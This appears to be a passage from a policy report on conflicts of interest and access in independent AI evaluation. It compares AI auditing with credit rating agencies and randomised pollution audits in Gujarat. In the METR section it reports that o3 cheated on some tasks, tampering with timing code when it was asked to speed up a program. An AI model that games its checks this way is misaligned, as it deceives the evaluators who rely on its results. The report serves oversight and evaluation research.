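Evaluators had started to write rules for themselves before the accord. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations of AI, in three areas:

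- **Independence.** The developer's influence over the evaluator must be limited. The clearest rule is the ban on pay that depends on the result.
- **Access.** The evaluator needs enough access to the model, and enough information about it, to support the conclusions it draws.
- **Transparency.** Readers should be able to learn the conditions under which the evaluator worked, including its ties to the developer.

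The three areas depend on each other. An evaluator with no financial ties may still have seen too little to say anything useful, and readers can only learn this if the evaluator discloses what it saw. AEF-1 therefore covers more than the accord, whose only condition on the auditor is that it be "independent".

AEF-1 is a minimum standard that still lets developers pay their own evaluators. It is also voluntary. An evaluator that breaks it loses some standing among its peers but doesn't lose a licence, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator that never adopted them. In December, the companies could have closed off that option by agreeing to hire only evaluators that follow AEF-1 or a stricter standard.

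In "Frontier AI Auditing", Brundage and colleagues go further, recommending registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. A register is the easiest of these to introduce. It could list each auditor's shareholdings, former employers and clients. It would be more useful if it were public, because a developer's competitors and critics could then look for ties that the auditor had played down.

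Limiting the other services that auditors may sell is harder in AI than it looks. Accountants work under such limits by law, but they have a settled idea of what counts as an audit. An AI evaluator that gets around a model's safeguards will usually explain how, which gives the developer much of what it needs to fix the fault. A sensible rule might let evaluators explain faults but bar them from selling repairs.

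Brundage and colleagues leave open how much revenue from one client is too much. The 10 or 15% that counts as a threat in other fields would be a hard limit for a specialist auditor to stay under. Even if it won contracts with all six signatories of the accord, earned the same from each and had no other income, each client would supply 16.7% of its revenue. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and ten to reach 10%. An auditor that did serve all six would also have no rival to check its work.

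A strict cap on revenue share could replace one conflict of interest with another, because the large consulting and accounting firms that could easily meet it are also the most likely to sell other services to AI developers or build on their models. A nonprofit funded by large donations avoids both conflicts, but its independence then depends on its donors.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is the paper's corresponding author and founded its main institution, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI had raised about $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, from donors including the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former staff of frontier developers. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI products and is behind the AIUC-1 certificate, which Desai praises because it requires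 fresh technical tests every quarter. The company would gain if more AI companies had to prove that their systems are safe, and Fathom wants the same outcome for IVOs. These interests favour more auditing, so they are a reason for caution about the paper's case that audits are needed. They give less reason to doubt its rules on conflicts of interest, which would mostly make auditors' work harder.

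### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented failure of disclosure in AI evaluation involves FrontierMath, a mathematics test released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

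Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time. Until then it had not told the public that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians did not know either. After a contractor who had worked on the problems complained online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch.

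OpenAI had also received most of the problems and their solutions. It had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Besiroglu mentioned a hold-out set, problems withheld from OpenAI so that Epoch could test models fairly, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still being developed. So when OpenAI announced its result, outsiders had to rely on a verbal agreement they hadn't known about.

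Even if a developer kept that promise, access to the problems could help it in ways that weren't open to OpenAI's competitors. The developer could compare several versions of a model on the real test and pick the one that did best, or notice which branches of mathematics came up most and gather more training data on them.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, while OpenAI had announced a score about two and a half times as high. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, on a different selection of problems. The gap is better evidence of the need for independent testing than of misconduct, because a developer can report a much higher score than an outside tester does without breaking any rule.

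Epoch made three changes. It published who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell contributors about funding and data access at the outset. And it set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI later funded a harder set of 48 problems, called Tier 4, of which Epoch held back 20. Epoch therefore continued to take OpenAI's funding and relied on disclosure and held-out problems to manage the conflict of interest.

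If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on a hold-out set the developer hasn't seen, the developer has probably trained on the problems it saw. But small sets can only reveal large differences. For a model that can solve 25% of the problems without such training, a test with 250 seen and 50 unseen problems will often produce a gap of several percentage points by luck alone, and only a gap of about 13 points or more would be convincing at the usual 95% standard. With Tier 4's 28 seen and 20 unseen problems, the gap would have to be about 25 points. An unfair gain of ten points would probably go undetected in either case.

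The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that the UK AISI summarises, has proposed that evaluators state the purpose and method of each test as openly as possible and withhold only details that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate the test. This rule would let Epoch keep its test problems secret but not its funder, because knowing who paid for a test doesn't help a model pass it.

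### METR's policy of taking no fees

METR is stricter than Epoch about money. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations. It does accept free model access and computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. The credits are worth money, but METR can't use them to pay salaries, so losing them would harm its research more than it would threaten the organization's survival.

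The policy removes the fee, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission. OpenAI gave METR about three weeks with o3 before releasing the model in April 2025. METR reported that because it had little time and used only simple supporting software, the model might be more capable than the results showed. It also reported that o3 had cheated on some tasks. In one, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but instead tampered with the code that timed it.

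OpenAI still gave METR early access to GPT-5 a few months later. This time it also let the evaluators see the model's reasoning and answered a list of their questions about how the model had been trained. This is some evidence that an evaluator that takes no fees can publish awkward findings and keep its access. But it is only one case, and cheating on a test is a less damaging finding than one that would have stopped a launch.

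In return for better access, METR worked on GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR disclosed these conditions in the report and said they did not apply to the other reports on its site. Anthropic made a similar trade with METR in October 2026, giving the evaluators employee-like access while keeping the right to require some redactions.

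Some control of this kind is reasonable, because a company that shows outsiders its secrets needs a way to keep them confidential. But communications staff are there to protect the company's image. A narrower arrangement would let the company's security staff remove secrets from the report and require the evaluator to publish the number of removals and the reason for each.

### Depending on a company for access

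The formula in the first section can be extended to cover an evaluator that needs a developer's permission more than its money. Let *A* be what the evaluator would lose along with its access. Honesty then pays when

*p* × *L* > *q* × (*F* + *A*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator would lose $5 million in donations if one developer shut it out, because donors want to hear about the newest models. An honest report has a 40% chance of ending the relationship, and exposure of a lenient report would cost the evaluator $30 million. If the evaluator also expected $10 million in future fees from the developer, honesty would cost it $6 million on average, and would make financial sense only if a lenient report had more than a 20% chance of being exposed. Without the fees, honesty would cost $2 million on average, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. In this example, refusing fees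 greatly reduces the pressure to be lenient but doesn't eliminate it.

A developer can also withdraw access more quietly than payment, because an evaluator's contract visibly ends when the developer stops paying. If the developer offers two weeks of access instead of three, or stops sharing the model's reasoning, it can blame the launch schedule or security, and the evaluator may not know whether it is being punished.

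Poor access weakens a report even when the evaluator feels no pressure and softens nothing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that an evaluator's access shapes its entire method. A model can also answer the same question differently on different days, so evaluators have to repeat their tests, and an evaluator with little time will repeat them less. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 200 attempts. An evaluator with time for 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions, so penalties for leniency can't solve this part of the problem.

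Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pool money in a common fund, with the first contribution coming through the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator paid by the fund would depend less on any one company's fees, but it would still have to ask each company for access to its model. The developers' position, as stated in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), is that they should use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company.

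Evaluators can avoid asking companies for access by testing models after release, as any customer could. Epoch did this when it found that the public o3 scored about 10%. But such tests come too late to prevent a dangerous launch, and they can't cover models that a company uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues suggest grading audits by how much they rely on the company's word, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors work for a limited time and rely heavily on information the company provides. At the highest, they check continuously and could detect a company trying to deceive them. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A company that restricted its auditor would then receive a lower grade, visible to customers and insurers, instead of a favourable report that mentions its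 limitations near the end.

The grades would work best if developers had to give every qualified evaluator the same minimum access, because a company can't use access as a reward if it owes it to everyone. The accord sets no minimum. An auditor hired by 31 December will see what its contract allows, and it will have to negotiate that contract with the company it is about to judge.

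## Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have taken most of their income from the companies they judge for about fifty years, long enough for economists to measure how this client-pays model affects their ratings. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale that runs from AAA for the safest debts to D for debts in default. Ratings of BBB- or better count as "investment grade", and investors call anything lower "junk".

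Ratings save investors from having to study thousands of bonds themselves, but regulation also made ratings necessary. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, explained that the capital a US bank had to hold depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and that some pension funds could not hold junk bonds. A borrower therefore needed a good rating to sell bonds to many investors, even those who doubted the rating. For many of these purposes, only ratings from SEC-recognised agencies counted. Ten agencies had that status in 2008, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch shared more than 90% of the market.

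### Who pays for the rating

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, they switched to charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt, just as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). The public benefited from the switch because anyone could now read a rating for free. By 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

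Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. In simplified form, their estimate is

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974)

A change in the economy should affect both agencies' ratings, so comparing them cancels it out. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose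 issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

This is good evidence that who pays affects the rating, but it doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those of agencies paid by investors. Issuers may share more confidential information with an agency they have hired, so some of S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. Both effects could be real, but better information does not easily explain why ratings rose where fees were high, unless S&P also did more work for bigger fees. AI developers may likewise share more with an assessor they have hired, so a ban on direct payment could reduce the assessor's information as well as its income.

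### Shopping for a AAA rating

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Some investors were paid before all the others, so an agency could rate their securities AAA even when many of the loans were risky.

Moody's and S&P used published accounts to rate nearly all public US corporate bonds, whether or not the company paid, so a company could not escape a harsh rating by refusing to pay. But to rate a bundle of mortgages, they needed data from the bank, which could withhold it from an agency it expected to be strict. An assessor of an unreleased AI model depends on the developer in the same way.

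Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a security AAA. A bank that consults three agencies and publishes only the highest rating has about a 49% chance of getting a mistaken AAA.

*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) looked for signs of shopping in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks built mostly out of other mortgage securities. CDOs rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks had published only the most favourable rating. Levin, who led a Senate investigation of the agencies, reported that 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007, had since been downgraded to junk.

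The investigation also found direct evidence of commercial pressure. One S&P analyst complained that an updated rating model was months late because staff had to "massage" figures for risky mortgages "to preserve market share". A Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a fee on the understanding that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings", although Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. Bankers sometimes pushed the agencies to remove analysts who resisted them.

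But bias explains only part of the 93% figure. The agencies had little data on the newer kinds of mortgage and failed to allow for widespread fraud by lenders and borrowers, so strictly independent agencies would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

The agencies might have corrected their ratings sooner. In July 2006 S&P changed its model to require a 40% larger cushion against losses for subprime securities rated BBB, but it did not apply the new model to securities it had already rated. Levin thought that applying it would have led to downgrades and angered issuers. An AI assessor that improves its tests will have a similar reason not to retest the systems it has already certified.

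### Ratings after Fitch grew

US policymakers had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings, and Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test this. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in different industries between 1995 and 2006, controlling for general trends and fixed differences between industries.

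Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's competitors gave companies higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share went with a rise equivalent to moving about one company in five up one step, such as from A- to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the effect shrank to one company in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker.

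Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects smaller future profits has less to lose if investors stop trusting it. A licensed private regulator with too few clients likewise has less to lose from damaging its reputation.

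Fitch's growth was not random across industries, however, so something else about the industries where it grew could have raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn considered and rejected several such explanations. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's study also covers only corporate bonds, so it can't show that competition caused the failures in mortgage securities.

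Results from other markets are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also finds that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Errors in bond ratings can take much longer to appear, because many bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they mature. Competition among AI assessors is therefore more likely to help with common faults, which users notice quickly, than with rare catastrophes.

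### Does reputation keep agencies honest?

The agencies' defenders argue that no issuer would pay for a rating that investors did not believe, so an agency that sells lenient ratings makes them worthless. Becker and Milbourn cite some evidence for this, a 2003 study of Moody's and S&P in which concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. But the study's data end in 2002, before the agencies issued their worst mortgage ratings. A stock analyst reported S&P's position as "reputation is more important than revenues" in June 2007, a month before the mass downgrades of mortgage securities started.

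The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings as less biased than the alternatives. It notes that even in the mortgage markets, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ratings. This shows that the agencies could rank risks, but many buyers also relied on AAA to mean that losses were very unlikely. If, for example, 30% of AAA securities and 80% of BBB securities defaulted, the ranking would be correct but the AAA ratings would still be disastrous.

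Rating agencies don't always lose business by being generous. *Do rating agencies benefit* studies a recalibration that gave clients of Moody's and Fitch higher ratings. The two agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share. The recalibration may have made the ratings more accurate, but it would still have taught the agencies that higher ratings bring in business.

Making investors pay for ratings again would not remove every conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want the higher returns of risky bonds, and a good rating lets them hold those bonds with less capital. An AI developer's customers could also prefer a lenient assessor if a certificate protected them from lawsuits.

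### Separating sales staff, disclosing more and assigning the assessor

After the crisis, regulators further separated the people who rate debt from the people who sell ratings. Le Pallec (2022), in *Written Testimony of Yann Le Pallec*, told Congress that regulation and company policy bar sales considerations from influencing S&P's analysts or the staff who develop its methods. This protects an analyst from negotiating a fee with a bank while rating its securities. But the firm still needs the bank's business, and senior managers still decide whom to promote and how many analysts to hire.

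US rating agencies must also disclose more about their methods and past performance, which helps investors who have time to compare agencies. The 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Issuers should have less reason to shop for a high rating now that it brings fewer legal benefits.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to go further, with an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, under the SEC, to choose which agency gave each new mortgage security or similar product its initial rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought more from agencies of its choice. House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study, which SEC staff published in December 2012. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 but has never adopted the plan.

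The case for the board is that an agency could no longer win its next assignment by pleasing the issuer. A bank could still buy a second, more generous rating, but investors could compare it with the assigned one. Small agencies could also prove themselves without first having to attract issuers.

Opponents doubted that a board could tell good agencies from bad ones. If it assigned work at random, weak agencies would get as much as strong ones and have little reason to improve. If it rewarded accuracy, it might have to wait years for enough defaults to judge the ratings. Investors might also treat an assigned rating as having the government's approval, and the industry could put pressure on the board. The Senate's investigators suggested that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Panel*, but accuracy would take just as long to measure for a ranking.

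These difficulties are real, but several also arise when issuers choose their own rating agencies. Issuers can't measure accuracy any faster than a board could, and they have less reason to try. Nobody tested assignment in the bond market, so the best field test comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat.

### Europe's month of comment

The EU requires something that neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act asks of an IVO: a private assessor must consult the public on its methods. The rule is in Article 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), as amended in 2013. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises rating agencies, publishes the current text. According to ESMA, an agency that wants to introduce a new methodology, or make a material change that could affect a rating, must take these steps:

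1. It publishes the proposal on its website, with a detailed explanation of the reasons and implications.
2. It invites comments for one month.
3. When it makes the change, it immediately informs ESMA and publishes the new methodology, an explanation, the start date and the results of the consultation.
4. It publishes the responses, except those whose writers asked for confidentiality.
5. It reviews the affected ratings within six months and redoes those that the change affects.

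Under the last step, S&P could not have left its old mortgage ratings alone after improving its model in 2006.

The rule also has weaknesses. The agency is the first to judge whether a change is material. It has to publish the results of the consultation, but the article does not require it to answer each significant objection, as notice and comment would. An issuer can ask for its response to stay secret, which hides the kind of lobbying that the rule could expose. The regulation forbids public authorities from interfering with the content of a methodology, so ESMA can insist on a consultation but can't order the agency to accept good advice.

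### How S&P revised its test for insurers

S&P's longest recent consultation was about how it judges whether insurers hold enough capital to survive heavy losses. S&P published its first draft on 6 December 2021. Insurers invest in bonds, so S&P has to estimate how risky those bonds are, including ones it has never rated. The draft would have used S&P's own ratings where they existed, and could have treated bonds as riskier if only S&P's competitors had rated them.

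S&P had about half of the US ratings market, according to CREFC's *S&P Drops Proposed Notching and Mapping Elements of Insurer Risk-Based Capital Methodology*. Under S&P's plan, an insurer that wanted a good rating would have had a reason to buy bonds rated by S&P, which would have given bond issuers a reason to hire S&P. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that critics called the plan a "power grab".

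Many respondents represented companies with money at stake. ACLI, which represents life insurers, supported some changes and asked for clearer reasons for others. The Structured Finance Association's *Response to S&P Global Ratings’ Request for Comment* (2022) asked S&P to reconsider part of the proposal. The antitrust division of the US Department of Justice (2022) warned that penalising insurers for holding bonds rated by S&P's competitors could raise significant concerns under competition law. The association of state insurance regulators wrote to Congress.

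S&P Global Ratings (2022) extended the deadline twice and withdrew the disputed part on 9 May, two days before Le Pallec testified about it. Le Pallec denied any commercial motive and said S&P only wanted to be cautious about assets it had not examined. S&P attributed the withdrawal to the comments, but the prospect of an antitrust case probably influenced the decision more than an ordinary comment would.

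S&P published a second draft in May 2023. The Department of Justice replied again, asking S&P to name the tables it would use to convert competitors' ratings and to confirm that it would not mark those ratings down. S&P published the final method in November, and S&P Global Ratings' *RFC Process Summary* (2023) describes the comments.

| What commenters wanted | What S&P did |
|---|---|
| No marking down of competitors' ratings | Agreed to use regulators' conversion tables without adjustment |
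| Names of the conversion tables | Gave US and European tables as examples |
| More credit for hedging, meaning investments that offset losses on certain annuities; US regulators effectively allow 95% | Raised the maximum from 75% in the draft to 80% |
| No increase in the natural-catastrophe test from a one-in-250-year loss to a one-in-500-year loss | Kept the increase |
| No 20% reduction in the value of cash and investments held by some parent companies | Kept the reduction |

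Public comment clearly improved the method in one respect, by removing a rule that could have favoured S&P's own business. Insurers also won more credit for hedging and lower charges for critical-illness insurance, but it is harder to judge whether those changes improved the method. S&P said it was more likely to make changes when commenters supplied data or a workable alternative. That is a sensible way to treat evidence, but it may favour insurers, who have far more data than their policyholders.

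There is little sign that insurers captured the method as a whole. S&P estimated that the first draft could change up to 10% of insurers' ratings, with more upgrades than downgrades. S&P Global Ratings' *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy* (2023) gave almost the same estimate for the final version. But the process took nearly two years, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. An AI assessor could consult for the EU's minimum of one month on most changes, and could use an urgent test before the consultation closed, provided that it reviewed the results afterwards.

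US law requires less than EU law. Under SEC rules from 2014, an agency's board must approve its methods, and the agency must promptly publish material changes, the reasons for them and the likelihood that they will alter current ratings. It does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or release any it receives. S&P consults Americans as well because EU law and its own policy require it to publish proposals, and a large agency has little reason to use different methods in the US and the EU. An agency that operated only in the US could announce a finished method, and outsiders would learn of any mistake only after it had begun to affect ratings.

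## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Senate's plan to assign rating agencies never took effect, but researchers have tested assigning pollution auditors to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

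### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to undergo an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

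The scheme had safeguards on paper, including accreditation and compulsory rotation. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a comparison of audit systems in many industries, found accreditation wherever the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, but compulsory rotation in only a minority of cases.

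Neither worked well. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile mill cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following them up.

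### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on 473 factories, mostly textile mills, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of the factories to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
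| Who pays, and how much | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment tested central payment but not a levy on the factories. The fee covered the measurements and left a small profit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned the highest rate and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest rate, which kept the average at 45,000 rupees.

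The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. They had no commercial reason to favour or undermine the auditors, because their own licences covered a different class of factory. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

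### Readings just below the limit

The readings for fine particles in boiler smoke show most clearly how auditors had under-reported pollution. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Clustering below a limit doesn't prove fraud. Factories might clean up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most factories could meet. But in either case the colleges' readings would have clustered too, and they didn't. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring.

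Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 95% ranges below come from the study's standard errors. Pollution levels are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the new rules | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | −23 points | −31 to −16 |
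| Average pollution | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water pollution | −0.30 | −0.61 to +0.01 |
| Air pollution | −0.05 | −0.16 to +0.06 |
| Readings that were really within the limit | +3 points | −3 to +8 |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules. This is close to the overall result, so the improvement did not come simply from the new rules attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. For fine particles, auditors under the new rules still put 39% of factories in the narrow band below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

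### Did the factories pollute less?

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction, but the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations and their other readings were also high.

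The dirtiest factories made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because of how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity over 70% of the time when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was under 50%. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and honest reporting barely changed the share of readings within the limit.

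Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also note that the results might weaken after two years, for example if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every factory under the new rules got all three. Duflo and colleagues think each measure needs the others, and their reasoning is sound, though untested. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, whoever paid the fee. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would have a reason to skip it.

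The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other three changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules (95% range 0.08 to 0.44). The bonus probably caused the jump, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors had already reported more pollution under the new rules in the first year, so the other three changes had some effect without the bonus. But the 80% fall in false reports was measured at the end of the second year, when all four changes were in force.

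Gujarat has kept only part of that package. In 2015 the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. Software assigns the auditors so that officials can't choose who audits whom, and factories now pay the fee. As of 2019, the board had not introduced on-site re-checks, which 3ie suggests could be due to a shortage of money or staff, or to the influence of existing auditors. The experiment therefore can't show how accurate the statewide audits are.

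Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment for environmental audits and leave the fees to later guidelines. But an auditor's tasks under the rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. The guidelines will need to specify whether companies can still choose some of their own auditors.

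### Emissions tests in New York

Drivers in New York State choose which private station tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a station that lost them also lost their repair work, which is worth far more than the test.

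Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in a station's pass rate (95% range 0.04 to 0.14). Because only about 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor probably had about three times this effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years.

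Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the results of cars from 2001 or later, whose tests were harder to cheat by erasing stored fault codes. New stations, which badly needed customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. These patterns point to leniency, although Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove competition caused it, since stations don't choose their locations at random. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, used methods designed to deal with that problem on 22.5 million Swedish car inspections. They also found that competition increased leniency, even though Sweden had designed its market to discourage it.

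New York already had a fixed price and re-checks. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations and revoked 66 licences. These measures may have reduced leniency, but they did not remove the link between competition and pass rates. This fits Duflo and colleagues' view that re-checks are weak while customers can choose the assessor. A fixed fee could even increase leniency, because it leaves assessors fewer honest ways to compete.

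### How far the results carry over to AI

A second pollution reading can expose a false one because everyone agrees on the unit, the method and the limit. Some AI tests are nearly as standardized. A supervisor with access to the same model could rerun an automated test more easily than a college could send engineers to a factory. The supervisor would have to act quickly or keep a copy of the model, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

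Re-checks would work less well for broader judgements, such as whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are good enough. If two assessors disagree about that, the first may have been lenient or may have weighed the evidence differently. Paying assessors for accuracy would also be risky here, because a bonus for matching the second opinion would give them a reason to guess what the second assessor would think and to leave out an unusual but correct warning.

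A supervisor of AI auditors would also have far fewer cases from which to detect a pattern. In Gujarat, 566 pairs of readings from factories under the old rules were enough to estimate the rate of false compliance to within about five percentage points. If a dozen frontier developers each received two reports a year and the supervisor re-checked every verdict, a year would produce 24 pairs, with a margin of error of roughly 22 points. The supervisor might need years to detect anything but gross leniency. Comparing individual test results would provide more data, but only for the parts of an assessment that somebody can repeat.

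Random assignment should carry over to AI better, because it helps mainly by taking the choice of assessor away from the developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. If only three assessors could judge frontier AI, a developer would get the same one again about a third of the time, but it still couldn't replace an assessor for being strict. Letting developers choose among the three would still be risky, even with so few, because in New York the first competitor had the largest effect.

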